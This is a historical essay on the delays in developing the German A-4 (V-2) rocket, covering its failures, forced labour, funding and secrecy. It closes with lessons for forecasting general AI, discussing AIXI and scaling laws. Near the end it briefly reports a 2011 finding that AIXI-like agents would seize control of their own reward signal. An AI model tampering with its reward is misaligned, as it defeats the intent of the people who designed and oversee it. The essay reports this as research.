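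A real rocket is harder to assess than this, because its parts affect one another. The engine shakes the valves, relays and pipes all at once, and a part that works on the bench may fail when the engine starts. Only a test of the whole rocket can reveal such a fault, and a rare fault takes many rockets to find. If a fault destroys one rocket in ten, a team needs 29 launches for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. By 9 July 1943 the group had attempted 32 launches.

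Dornberger concluded that an automatic weapon could be no better than its most insignificant part, and that reliability through simplicity should be the first law of designing one. By the time the group learnt this, it had fixed most of the A-4's design, including an engine with 18 injector cups.

### What the sea had hidden

Until August 1943 the rockets flew along the Baltic coast, past a line of tracking stations. Each carried bags of dye, and observers took the coloured patch on the water to mark where the rocket had landed intact. But a rocket that broke apart a few kilometres up would also have left dye in the sea. Some of the flights that looked successful, perhaps even the October 1942 flight, may have broken up in the air.

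British bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17–18 August 1943. By Dornberger's count, they killed 735 people, more than 500 of them foreign construction workers in a nearby camp. Thiel died with his family. The bombs missed the wind tunnel and the large test stands, and launches resumed at Peenemünde on 6 October. But the Army moved most of its test firing to Blizna, in south-eastern Poland, where crews began firing rockets across occupied country on 5 November.

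The website WW2 Aerial Recon Studies describes Blizna as rudimentary compared with Peenemünde. It had an assembly building, a narrow-gauge railway and four storage sheds, and crews launched from nearby fields with equipment that travelled by road. This was closer to wartime conditions and let the soldiers who would fire the rockets practise. On 4 May 1944, the day a reconnaissance aircraft photographed the site, crews launched three rockets. Two failed, and the third flew 250 kilometres and broke up in the air.

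According to Dornberger, 10 per cent of the rockets in this period lost thrust just after launch and fell back on the site, 20 per cent exploded during the climb, and 40 per cent flew the entire course and then exploded two to three miles (three to five kilometres) above the ground. If all three figures are shares of the rockets launched, 70 per cent were lost.

| Stage | Rockets starting the stage | Lost | Share that survived it |
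|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-off | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Climb | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Descent | 70 | 40 | 43% |

Only 30 of every 100 rockets reached the ground intact. Preventing every failure at lift-off would have raised that number to 33, and preventing every break-up on descent would have raised it to 70.

The launch records broadly support him, though the results were worse in some weeks. They list 86 launches or attempts at Blizna between 20 April and the end of May 1944. In 39 (45 per cent), the rocket flew more than 200 kilometres and then burst in the air. Another 35 failed in other ways, and only 12 rockets came down in one piece. Von Braun had assured a government commission in September 1943 that development was practically complete.

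### Three causes

The engineers had very little evidence to explain these failures. From the end of 1943 they had telemetry, or radio measurements, but it covered only a few points in the rocket, and Dornberger recalled that it showed only what happened after the first fault. In January 1944 the first rocket from the new underground factory exploded three seconds after ignition. Hartmut Kütchen, the engineer in charge of the test stand, complained that they had blown up a million marks and could only guess at the cause, which an instrument costing as much as a small motorcycle could have recorded.

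The group tested individual parts, ran complete rockets on the ground under simulated flight conditions, and kept launching. Crews also fired some rockets straight up from the Greifswalder Oie. One of them reached 176 kilometres on 20 June 1944, becoming the first man-made object to pass 100 kilometres, which many people now use as the edge of space.

Many of the A-4's failures at lift-off happened because vibration opened a relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed against a spring. This cut the thrust, and the rocket fell back to the ground full of propellants. A relay's moving arm has a natural frequency, and if the engine shakes the relay at that frequency, the arm swings much further than the frame around it. At 100 cycles a second, a shake with a peak acceleration equal to gravity moves the frame by only 0.025 millimetres. With light damping, the arm could swing 25 times as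 far, about 0.6 millimetres, which may be enough to open the contacts. The engineers made the contacts sturdier.

The same vibration loosened fittings in the propellant pipes, so alcohol or oxygen could leak into the tail near the flame. Many of these rockets exploded at 1,200 to 1,800 metres, around 15 to 18 seconds after launch. The engineers bent the pipes into curves that put less strain on the joints.

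The break-ups on descent took much longer to explain. The group first suspected that pressure in the alcohol tank was too high, but after five months of firing in Poland the engineers still had no answer. An Army general recommended posting observers where the rockets fell, so around May 1944 Dornberger and von Braun set up camp in the middle of the target area. In late May the engineers also began measuring the temperature at the rocket's tip.

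They eventually traced the fault to the outer skin of the curved section behind the nose. The pressure of oncoming air is half its density multiplied by the square of the speed. At a height of four kilometres, a rocket still moving at 1,000 metres per second meets

½ × 0.82 × 1,000² ≈ 410,000 pascals

or about four atmospheres. On the way up the figure never rose much above two-thirds of an atmosphere, because the rocket was still slow when the air was thick. On the way down the skin was also hot, at about 600 °C. Mild steel at that temperature keeps about half of its strength and a third of its stiffness, and this steel was about 0.6 millimetres thick.

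A thin, soft panel in a fast airstream can flutter. When it bends, the air pressure over it changes, which can bend it further on the next swing. According to Dornberger, the skin fluttered until it burst, air rushed in, and the rocket blew apart.

The remedy was a second layer of metal riveted around the weak section, a cuff that the crews nicknamed "tin trousers". A sheet's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness, so two sheets are eight times as stiff as one if they are joined perfectly, but twice as stiff if they slide freely over each other. Riveted sheets fall between the two. A steel cuff as thick as the skin and 1.5 metres long would weigh about 37 kilograms and shorten the range by about five kilometres.

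On 30 August 1944 an SS unit received orders to test 80 rockets with the cuff. Dornberger said that the group found the cause only in the last months of the war, so it probably tried the cuff before it was sure of the cause. He judged that the cuff "improved the situation noticeably", and the launch records support his judgement. Among rockets with a recorded ending, the share that came down whole rose from about one in five in April and May 1944 to nearly three in five in November and December. But the later records give no ending for many flights, and other changes may also have helped.

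The Army began firing A-4s at cities in September 1944, before the engineers had stopped all the break-ups in flight. The remaining break-ups also made the warhead less effective. A sensitive fuse might have gone off when a rocket broke up in the air, so the engineers had to choose one that needed a hard blow. At 800 metres per second, a warhead that explodes a hundredth of a second after impact is already eight metres into the ground. Dornberger admitted that the result was usually just a big hole. German industry never managed to mass-produce a fuse that would go off 30 to 60 feet (9 to 18 metres) above the ground.

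### Sixty thousand changes

According to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the Army's commander-in-chief ordered a factory for mass production at Peenemünde in November 1938, almost four years before the first long A-4 flight. The Army expected trouble moving such an unfamiliar machine from workshop to factory, so it wanted the two side by side. In October 1939 it asked for 9,000 construction workers to finish the plant by May 1941. Neufeld calls the project ill-conceived. He argues that a factory finished on time would have been ready too early, because the rocket was not fit for large-scale production until 1944.

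Hitler signed the order for mass production of the A-4 on 22 December 1942. By then the group had attempted seven launches, and one rocket had flown a long way. On 26 May 1943 a commission came to Peenemünde to decide between the A-4 and the Air Force's V-1. It watched one A-4 fly 265 kilometres and another fall into the sea after 27. Both V-1s launched that day crashed. The commission recommended mass-producing both weapons.

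Peenemünde itself built only about 250 A-4s, in batches for testing. A skilled workshop can change one rocket and test the result, but in a factory each change means new drawings, perhaps new tools, and a decision about the parts already in store. According to Dornberger, the group issued about 60,000 changes between the time it thought it was ready to freeze the design and the end of the war. That is more than 90 a day if the period began in the summer of 1943. In mid-1944 the factory still had no complete list of the rocket's parts.

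Dornberger put much of the blame on his engineers, who kept having new ideas and wanted production to wait for them. He called the move from development to production the most trying period of the programme, and said that nobody on hand was qualified to manage it. But the failures in Poland show that many of the changes were unavoidable. The sturdier relay contacts, the new pipes and the cuff all came after the order for mass production. Freezing the design in 1943 would have meant building thousands of rockets with undiscovered faults.

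### The prisoners at the Mittelwerk

Dornberger's lecture mentions the underground factory near Nordhausen, in Thuringia, but leaves out the people who worked there. Concentration-camp prisoners built most of the A-4s. The factory was called the Mittelwerk, and its workers came from the Dora camp.

Neufeld explained in the National WWII Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019) that by 1943 the war in the Soviet Union had drained German factories of skilled workers. The leaders of the rocket programme, including its military head, Dornberger, decided with Speer's ministry to use prisoners of the SS to build the rocket. After the air raids that August, Hitler and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, moved assembly into the tunnels.

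At first the prisoners also lived in the tunnels, which were cold, dusty and filthy. Later the SS moved them to barracks outside. The prisoners included Soviet and Polish soldiers and civilians, members of the French and Belgian resistance, German communists, and Sinti and Roma. The SS sent a group of Hungarian Jews there in mid-1944. From September 1944 the factory made 600 to 700 rockets a month, and it made about 5,800 in all.

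No one can say how many rockets failed because starving people had assembled them under these conditions. The relay and the thin skin were design faults that would have caused trouble in rockets from any factory, but careless or hurried assembly could also have left pipe fittings loose.

Neufeld says in the National WWII Museum interview that up to 25,000 prisoners died in Dora and the camps that grew up around it, roughly 30 per cent of everyone who passed through them. He attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the A-4 programme. Attacks with the rocket killed about 5,000 Allied civilians and soldiers.

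## Which problem set the delay

An A-4 first flew its full course thirty-nine years after Tsiolkovskiy's rocket equation. For each problem, the table gives the year somebody first named it, the year somebody first solved it in a small rocket or engine, and the year the solution was good enough for the A-4.

| Problem | Named | First shown at small scale | Good enough for the A-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
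| Mass | 1903, Tsiolkovskiy | 1926, Goddard's first liquid-fuel rocket | 1942 |
| Cooling | 1903, Tsiolkovskiy | By 1934, the A-2's engine | 1941 |
| Pumping | 1903, Tsiolkovskiy | 1939, Goddard's turbine-driven pumps | 1942 |
| Control | 1903, Tsiolkovskiy | 1935, Goddard's gyroscope and vanes | 1942 |
| Guidance | 1936, Dornberger's requirement | 1939–40, A-5s that tilted on a fixed schedule | 1944, against large cities only |
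| Reliability | 1943, after the explosions at Peenemünde | – | Late 1944, in part |

Several of these dates involve judgement. The cooling date is the year Thiel's group settled the injector pattern. Mass, pumping and control are all dated 1942 because the flight of 3 October was the first to prove all three in a full-size rocket. Reliability has no small-scale date because a small rocket has fewer parts and they vibrate less.

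Tsiolkovskiy had named four of the six problems by 1903. On average, it took about 30 more years for anyone to solve each of these four at small scale, and about eight more for the Germans to solve it at the size of the A-4. The small-scale step took nearly four times as long even though it cost less, so technical difficulty alone explains the whole period poorly, though it explains the last ten years much better.

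### Did one problem hold up the rest?

Reliability came last, but the Germans could hardly have started on it sooner. Most of the faults appeared only in complete rockets, and they had no complete rocket until February 1942. Before that, the work reached these points:

- October 1939: the first A-5 with a working control system flew;
- April 1940: A-5s with control systems from all three suppliers had flown;
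- October 1940: one proposal for the A-4's pumps was still a modified fire pump;
- September 1941: Thiel's group settled the injector.

The engine and pumps were therefore about two years behind the controls. Neufeld estimated that the A-3's failure delayed the A-4 by at least a year, but the A-4 would have had to wait for its engine even if all four A-3s had flown perfectly. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society says that work on the A-4 waited while the A-5 was being perfected. That may be true of the airframe, but Thiel's engine group had its own test stands at Kummersdorf and probably lost less time.

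Propulsion came closest to being a bottleneck, a problem whose solution date sets the date of the whole machine. Solving it sooner would have helped only until the next unsolved problem stopped the work. If Thiel had found his injector in 1939, the rocket would still have lacked pumps. If the pumps had been ready too, it would still have lacked controls suited to its size, including the network that Hoelzer began to develop only after he arrived in the autumn of 1939. Solving all of propulsion early might have brought the first flight forward by a year or so, while solving any single part of it early would have saved months.

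The engineers also worked around problems they could not solve, which makes it harder to identify any one problem that set the delay. According to Hunley, Thiel's engineers settled for eighteen small injectors because they could not perfect a single large one in time. If they had insisted on the large injector, historians might now describe it as the problem that delayed the A-4.

A different problem delayed the weapon. Nearly two years passed between the October 1942 flight and the first attacks on cities, and the group spent most of that time looking for the causes of explosions and break-ups.

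### Was industry ready?

Dornberger attributed the revival of rocketry to three "fundamentals" that had become available since the early 1920s: cheap, mass-produced light metals, efficient oxidisers that people could handle, and accurate, reliable electronic equipment. He gave no further dates, but some can be found in the history of each industry.

Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found a cheap way to make aluminium in 1886. Between 1906 and 1909, the German metallurgist Alfred Wilm developed duralumin, an aluminium alloy about as strong as mild steel, and German airships had duralumin frames by 1914. Carl von Linde liquefied air on an industrial scale in 1895 and was separating pure oxygen from it by 1902. Strong aluminium alloy and pure oxygen were therefore both available a decade or more before Dornberger's date.

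Electronics came later than he said. Lee de Forest invented the triode, the first electronic amplifier, in 1906, and American telephone engineers used improved versions on a transcontinental line in 1915. But the tubes were made of glass and fragile. The copper-oxide diodes in Hoelzer's mixing unit date from 1934, and the rockets carried no telemetry before the end of 1943.

The A-4 depended on these industries to different degrees. Its tanks were light alloy and weighed 197 kilograms, while most of its body was thin steel. Steel tanks with walls of the same thickness would have weighed nearly 400 kilograms more. Each extra 100 kilograms reduced the range by 13 kilometres, so steel tanks would have reduced it by about 50 kilometres. Such a rocket would have missed Dornberger's requirement but still flown more than 200 kilometres. Without Hoelzer's electronics, the designers could have gone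 back to separate gyroscopes that measured the rate of turn, which would have added weight and labour.

Dornberger's list omits strong hydrogen peroxide, which did arrive late. In 1933 the works in Munich could offer Hellmuth Walter only a 60 per cent solution. A kilogram of that solution releases about 1.7 megajoules when it breaks down, but heating and boiling all the water it contains and produces takes about 1.9. It would therefore have driven the turbine with wet steam, which carries less energy and wears the blades. The 80 per cent solution became available only in the mid-1930s. Goddard, however, avoided the problem by driving his turbines with gas from a small separate chamber.

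Comparing countries is a harder test of Dornberger's explanation. The United States had more aluminium, more oxygen plants and a larger radio industry than Germany, and Britain and France were not far behind. By his account all four had the fundamentals by the mid-1920s, yet only Germany built a long-range rocket. Industrial capacity determined how early such a rocket could be built, and that date had passed well before 1932.

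Dornberger concluded from his fundamentals that any skilled group, in any country and under the same conditions, would necessarily have reached the same solutions. In the same lecture he listed about a dozen outstanding people at Peenemünde and said that losing any one of them would have delayed rocketry for decades. It is hard to see how both claims can be true. The first defended his team against the charge of copying, which Goddard made after examining captured A-4 parts in 1945, and the second gave the team credit for the invention.

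### Who paid?

Dornberger's best evidence on money is his account of Oberth's 1941 proposal. Oberth asked for $10,000 to develop a single-stage rocket with a range of 200 miles, roughly the A-4. By then the Army was well into spending the 300 million marks that it cost to establish and run Peenemünde, or about $120 million at the official exchange rate. Oberth's estimate was too low by a factor of about 12,000. Dornberger put the cost of a single finished A-4 at about $38,000, nearly four times what Oberth wanted for the whole development.

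Dornberger is the only source for the story, which he told to show that the theorists had no idea what development cost. It is still plausible, because Oberth's published weights for pumps and tanks were just as optimistic.

Goddard had more money than people often assume. According to American Heritage, he received $209,940 in grants between 1917 and 1941, more than any other American scientist received for a single project before the Second World War. Most of it came from the Guggenheim family, who gave about $188,500 according to Smithsonian magazine's *Reaching Toward Space*, or $183,500 according to Aerospace America's *Goddard and the 1920s space craze*.

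The table compares his work with the other main efforts. The German sum covers the whole research station, including its wind tunnel, oxygen plants and test stands.

| Effort | Money | People | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, 1917–41 | $209,940 | A few assistants | 985 pounds of thrust; 9,000 feet (2.7 km) high |
| Soviet groups, 1931–38 | State funds, mainly from 1933 | Volunteers, then a state institute | About 390 pounds of thrust for over a minute |
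| Caltech, 1936–42 | $11,000 in 1939, then growing Army contracts | A few students at first | 1,000-pound engine that helped an aircraft take off |
| German Army, 1932–45 | 300 million marks (about $120 million) | 4 in 1932, 300 in 1937, about 17,000 in 1943 | 55,000 pounds of thrust; 190 km on the first long flight |

Peenemünde cost about 570 times the total funding Goddard received, and its engine had 56 times the thrust of his best. Goddard therefore spent about a tenth as much per pound of thrust, but the comparison is crude because Peenemünde's money also paid for the wind tunnel, the guidance laboratories and about 250 rockets built there for testing. Without these, the engine would have been no use as a weapon.

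But money does not explain why the Germans overtook Goddard so early. The two A-2s of December 1934 climbed 1.4 and 2.2 miles. Until then, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry*, Goddard's best height was 2,000 feet, reached four years before. His rockets never flew as high as the second A-2. The German Army's group was still working in a corner of a proving ground, and Peenemünde did not yet exist, but the group had a test stand for engines five times as powerful as the A-2's and a workshop under a single chief. Goddard ran his project almost alone, designing pumps, gyroscopes and engines in turn.

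In the Soviet Union and the United States, much depended on what sponsors wanted, and nobody in either country had asked for a missile with a range of 250 kilometres. The Moscow society that flew the first Soviet liquid-fuel rocket in 1933 had so little money that its members joked that its initials stood for "group of engineers working for nothing". The state then merged it with a military laboratory. The Army was mainly interested in solid-fuel artillery rockets, which became the Katyusha, a cheap and effective weapon. In 1938 the secret police arrested Glushko and Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), a few students began testing rocket engines in 1936. Their first official funding, $1,000 and then $10,000 in 1939, came through the National Academy of Sciences for research on rockets to shorten aircraft take-offs.

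Neufeld told HistoryNet that nobody else was close to the Germans in liquid-fuel ballistic missiles during the war. The table supports this, but it cannot separate the effects of money and purpose, because only the German group had a sponsor who wanted a long-range rocket.

### Did shortages slow Peenemünde?

The early war years are a better test of whether money and resources set the delay, because the programme's share of both rose and fell while the same people worked on the same rocket.

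Dornberger blamed Hitler for the lost time. He said that Hitler removed Peenemünde from the priority list in November 1939, had dreamed that no such rocket would ever be fired at England, and had nothing to do with the programme until 1943. Dornberger judged that the weapon came at least two years too late.

Neufeld checked this against the Army's files. On 20 November 1939, during an ammunition shortage, Hitler cut the programme's steel from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month. Development was to go on as before, and most of the cut fell on the factory the Army wanted to build next to the research station. In September 1940 the programme dropped to third priority, and suppliers began to write that they could not fulfil their contracts. It rose to second priority within weeks, and by March 1941 development was back in the top category. The head of guidance and control reported that his department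 had met almost all its goals in 1940, the worst year for priorities.

Neufeld concludes that these troubles delayed the rocket itself by only a few months. He also found a record of a meeting in August 1941 at which Hitler called the rocket "of revolutionary importance for the conduct of warfare in the whole world". Dornberger wrote that record but left the meeting out of his memoirs.

The deadlines also weaken Dornberger's explanation. Before the war the Army expected a usable weapon in 1943. In September 1939, to protect the programme, it promised one by September 1941, and a month later Becker asked for an even earlier date. The first rockets hit cities in September 1944, so the peacetime estimate was about a year too early and the wartime promise three years too early. When Dornberger complained in October 1940 that priorities had already cost him nine months, he was measuring the delay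 against a date that nobody could have met. He had accepted these dates, so he had good reason to prefer an explanation that blamed Hitler.

Extra steel and workers in 1940 would therefore have saved little time. The main obstacle was a near-total lack of money before 1936 and technical problems afterwards.

### Why the German Army paid

Dornberger said the Army was looking for weapons not forbidden by the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German arms after the First World War. But Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that the treaty's omission of rockets was unimportant, "contrary to entrenched mythology".

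His own explanation focuses more on the people in charge. Weapons and Warfare agrees and says that the programme could hardly have started without Karl Becker, who believed that a surprise weapon could demoralise an enemy. Artillery officers ran the Army in the 1930s and readily believed that rockets could outperform guns. After 1933 the regime rearmed rapidly, with little regard for cost.

Fear of foreign competition also helped fund the A-4, although no other country was competing to build such a rocket. In December 1939 Dornberger told his superiors that France, Britain, the United States and Russia were all developing long-range rockets with the support of their armed forces, but he had almost no intelligence to back this up. In 1940 he treated the lack of news about Goddard since 1938 as a sign that the American military had taken over Goddard's work.

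A more careful customer than the German Army might well have refused the A-4. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who analysed bomber losses for the Royal Air Force during the war, wrote in The New York Review of Books that each A-4 took at least as much skilled labour and material as a modern fighter, and that Germany needed fighters far more. He blamed rivalry between the services, since the Luftwaffe had jets and the Army wanted an advanced project of its own. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that making the V-1 and the A-4 in 1944 and 1945 had cost as much as 24,000 fighters.

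So a failure of imagination doesn't fully explain why rockets had no sponsor in other countries. An American or British general who fully understood the rocket in 1935 could still have decided that bombers were a better use of the money, and for the war that followed he would have been right.

### Who read the theory?

Tsiolkovskiy's 1903 paper was in Russian, and according to Smithsonian magazine his ideas did not reach the West until the mid-1920s. This did limited harm because Goddard and Oberth each worked out the theory independently. Test data could not be derived from theory, so keeping it secret did more harm.

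Goddard launched the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926 and kept the details from the public for ten years. His assistants had to sign oaths of silence or risk losing their jobs. When he published in 1936, he gave no engineering details. Neufeld concludes that Goddard had no technical influence on the Germans.

Because Goddard had not published his results, the branch chief who dismissed liquid-fuel rockets in 1931 did not know that one had flown in Massachusetts five years earlier. There was also evidence in Berlin. By the end of 1931, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, an amateur group that rented an old munitions dump in the city had run 279 engine tests and launched 87 rockets. Officers from the Army's Ordnance branch visited the group in April 1932.

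With access to Goddard's work, the Germans might have had film cooling and a simpler control system sooner. At a generous estimate, that would have saved only a year or two out of ten, because none of his parts were near the size they needed.

The Army's own secrecy may have delayed the rocket almost as much. Dornberger said that until late 1939 he expected to develop it without much help from universities and industry. When the war began, he sent them a list of about a hundred problems, and he credited their answers with major progress. If he was right, asking earlier could have brought that progress sooner.

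Theory also helped to bring the engineers together, although Oberth had published no figures they could build from. Von Braun was a schoolboy when he ordered a copy of Oberth's book and was dismayed to find it full of mathematics, a subject he was bad at. He learnt the mathematics, joined the Berlin amateurs, and went from there to the Army in 1932. In the same circles he had met Arthur Rudolph and Walter Riedel, who designed the early engines.

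In *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002), the sociologist Bainbridge builds a theory on such recruitment. Since the 1970s he has argued that a social movement, more than ordinary military or commercial motives, drove the early development of space technology. In his view, enthusiasts like von Braun and Korolev took that movement on a "military detour" to obtain funds. He acknowledges that later historians, including Neufeld, put more weight on the needs of the German war machine, but replies that they concentrate on a later stage.

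Given the dates, Neufeld and Bainbridge could both be right about different years. Neufeld traces the Army's interest to the German rocket craze of the late 1920s, so the movement gave Becker the idea and some of his best people. After 1932 the enthusiasts depended on him, because they had no means of building a 25-ton engine and the Nazi regime soon closed down their groups. Bainbridge's claim would be stronger if a movement in any country had come close to building a large rocket without an army's support.

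Siddiqi (2004) notes that historians have usually told the Soviet, German and American stories as parallel and independent, with Goddard as a lone pioneer. Bainbridge describes an informal international network that spread the pioneers' ideas through publications. To the extent that ideas crossed borders, the efforts in the table above were not independent, and Germany's lead is weaker evidence of what any one country could have done alone.

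### How the lag depends on the starting date

The time it took to get from theory to a working rocket varies by a factor of seven, depending on the starting date.

| Starting point | Years to the first long flight, October 1942 | Years to first use as a weapon, September 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsiolkovskiy's equation, 1903 | 39 | 41 |
| Goddard's treatise, 1919 | 23 | 25 |
| Oberth's book, 1923 | 19 | 21 |
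| Goddard's first liquid-fuel flight, 1926 | 16 | 18 |
| Von Braun starts work for the Army, 1932 | 10 | 12 |
| Dornberger's requirement, March 1936 | 6½ | 8½ |
| Peenemünde opens, May 1937 | 5½ | 7½ |

The idea existed for 39 years, from 1903, before anyone made it work. For a German engineer, 1923 is a fairer start, because Oberth's book was the first full account of the theory in German. The engineering took ten years once an army began paying for it in 1932. Hardly anyone worked on the technical problems full time in the 29 years before that, so 39 years overstates how long they took to solve.

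The ten-year figure also has a weakness, because the funding was small at first. Four men formed the core of the group in 1932, and about 300 moved to Peenemünde in 1937. A team that had started with Peenemünde's resources might have finished in seven or eight years. It could hardly have finished in five, since the injector alone took four years and finding the cause of the break-ups took most of another.

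The German programme also shortened the delay for everyone else. Neufeld thinks the A-4 brought the intercontinental missile and the space launcher forward by as much as a decade. If the same applies to rockets of the A-4's own size, the delay from 1903 would have been closer to 50 years without the German Army.

### Could a funded programme have succeeded in 1915?

If lack of money was the main obstacle before 1932, an earlier sponsor should have led to an earlier rocket. Goddard applied for patents on a multistage rocket in October 1913 and on a rocket that burnt petrol with liquid nitrous oxide in May 1914, according to The Space Review.

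In 1915 a designer could already buy most of what went into the A-4, including liquid oxygen, alcohol, mild steel, centrifugal pumps, steam turbines and high-pressure gas bottles. Ships carried gyrocompasses, and the American inventor Lawrence Sperry had demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser for aircraft in Paris the year before. Wilhelm Nusselt published the basic theory of heat transfer to flowing fluids in 1915, so an engineer could have begun to estimate how hot the nozzle throat would get.

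He would have lacked concentrated hydrogen peroxide to drive the turbine, but he could have done without pumps, since even a pressure-fed A-4 would have flown about 200 kilometres. His tanks would have had to be steel, because duralumin loses much of its strength when welded, but at the pressure required, steel tanks weigh about the same as duralumin ones.

The gaps in knowledge were more serious. There was no suitable supersonic wind tunnel, and no theory of how a thin fin behaves above the speed of sound until Jakob Ackeret, a Swiss engineer, published one in 1925. The designer could have tested finned models by firing them from guns, but this would have been slow. He would have had to discover for himself that a control system needs a signal for the rate of turn. Kreiselgeräte knew this in 1937 and still lost four rockets. Without usable electronics, he would have had to guess the cause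 of every failure in flight.

None of these gaps looks large enough to have made an earlier long-range rocket impossible. If the Germans needed ten years with 1930s industry, a team of similar quality that started in 1915 might have needed twelve to fifteen. It would have flown a cruder and less accurate rocket between about 1927 and 1930, a dozen or more years before the A-4. This is a guess, and it assumes a sponsor willing to pay for a decade of failed tests.

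There was no such sponsor in 1915. An army at war wanted weapons within a year or two, and the Germans found that they could reach Paris by lengthening a gun. In the spring of 1918 the Paris Gun fired about 320 shells into the city, with little military effect. Karl Becker, one of the officers who worked on it, turned to rockets eleven years later.

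## What the rocket case can tell forecasters of general AI

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, defends exploratory engineering in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Exploratory engineering means working out from known physics whether a future technology is possible, and by what design. Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovskiy's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. An A-4 first rose above 100 kilometres 41 years later. Epoch AI's other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed about 19 years ahead of time that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around the world.

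In the essay, Epoch AI assumes that AI may soon automate research and asks how long a large AI workforce would then need to build a particular machine, such as a space probe that copies itself. The essay does not address when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI admits that it selected examples that suit its case, and that the record might look much worse if anyone could see all the failed attempts. It claims only that such studies can show a plausible route to a technology, given enough resources, without giving a date.

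Tsiolkovskiy's record supports that modest claim, with some reservations. He was right that a rocket could reach orbit, but he underestimated the mass ratio it would need. Epoch AI credits him with showing that solid fuels like gunpowder would not work. But all-solid-fuel rockets have put satellites into orbit since 1961, using several stages and propellants with far more energy than gunpowder. His calculation was a better guide to what was physically possible than to which designs would fail.

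A forecaster of AGI gains little from a proof of feasibility, because human beings are already generally intelligent. Tsiolkovskiy had no example in nature of a rocket to point to. Writers on AI who disagree about the route to AGI, and by decades about its date, still accept that the human brain shows it can be built.

The best-known rocket comparison in AI is about safety, not about when AGI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) describes a world whose engineers want to reach the Moon but have never discovered Newton's laws or calculus. He wrote it to explain why his institute studied the mathematics of making AI safe. Readers replied by debating whether engineers could learn safety through trial and error.

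### AIXI, an agent that nobody can build

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) applies the rocket precedent more directly to general AI. Before Sputnik, scientists worked out what physics implied for spaceflight, and the paper proposes using mathematical models to study future AI in a similar way. Its models derive from AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls his work the first mathematical theory of general AI.

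AIXI acts in rounds. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. To choose its next action, it would have to:

1. list every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, where each program represents one possible world;
2. strike out the programs that fail to reproduce everything it has seen so far;
3. give each remaining program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler worlds count for more;
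4. work out how much reward each plan of action would earn in each world, and take the first step of the plan with the highest weighted average.

Suppose only two programs survive, one 10 bits long and the other 12, each describing a possible world. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI treats the first world as 80 per cent likely and the second as 20 per cent likely. The left button earns 1 in the first world and nothing in the second, while the right button earns nothing in the first and 5 in the second. The left button's average reward is 0.8 and the right button's is 1.0, so AIXI presses the right button.

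AIXI learns by ruling out programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, it starts by allowing for every possible environment and narrows the range as data comes in. *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration, describes the theory as an attempt to say what rational behaviour would be "if computation weren't an issue".

Computation is a major obstacle because the list of programs is infinite and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Hutter defined a version that limits programs to ℓ bits in length and t steps of running time, but it needs on the order of t × 2^ℓ steps for each action. Even if ℓ were only 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to try. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ of them a second would take about 40,000 years to make a single decision.

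Muehlhauser and Hibbard judged that the original AIXI was not a subject for exploratory engineering, so they worked with finite versions. A rough approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games, though they acknowledged that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI is a fruitful path to human-level AI.

The theory of general AI has been more useful for predicting faults. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would seize control of their own reward signal instead of earning rewards as their designers intended. Similarly, decades before anyone had a liquid-fuel rocket, Tsiolkovskiy worked out that a rocket's thrust would always pass slightly to one side of its centre of mass, which could tip the rocket over.

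AIXI also has no body in the world it models. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes the objection that AIXI is connected to that world only by observations and actions, whereas a real computer is a physical object that the world can damage or alter. Tsiolkovskiy's equation left out gravity, but he could add it in the same paper. Including an agent in its own model of the world has proved much harder.

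### Scaling laws, which somebody measured

Scaling laws describe how AI models improve with size. Researchers train a series of language models and record how badly each one predicts the next word of a text it has not seen. This error, the loss, falls smoothly as the builders add computing power, training data and adjustable numbers inside the model. In the best-known set, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the loss fell roughly as

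C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing.

Builders can use such a law much as Dornberger's group used the rocket equation, to calculate what a bigger machine will gain before they pay for it. But a scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements of particular designs, whereas the rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum and holds for every rocket. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the 2020 paper has different curves for two kinds of network. A scaling law is therefore closer to a gunner's range table, which is reliable for guns already tested but no use for a new type.

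Dornberger's group knew that a range of 251 kilometres required a speed of about 1,600 metres per second, but nobody knows how low a model's loss would have to be for it to run a company or direct a laboratory, or whether any loss would be low enough. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Speed can be measured on such a scale, but a model that scores 80 per cent on a test is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40 per cent.

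OpenAI recently published how its models' perplexity, a number calculated from the loss, has improved over time. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, it also proposed that other companies do the same, so that the figure could measure the industry's pace. Perplexity could show how fast the models are improving at predicting text, but not how far they are from general AI.

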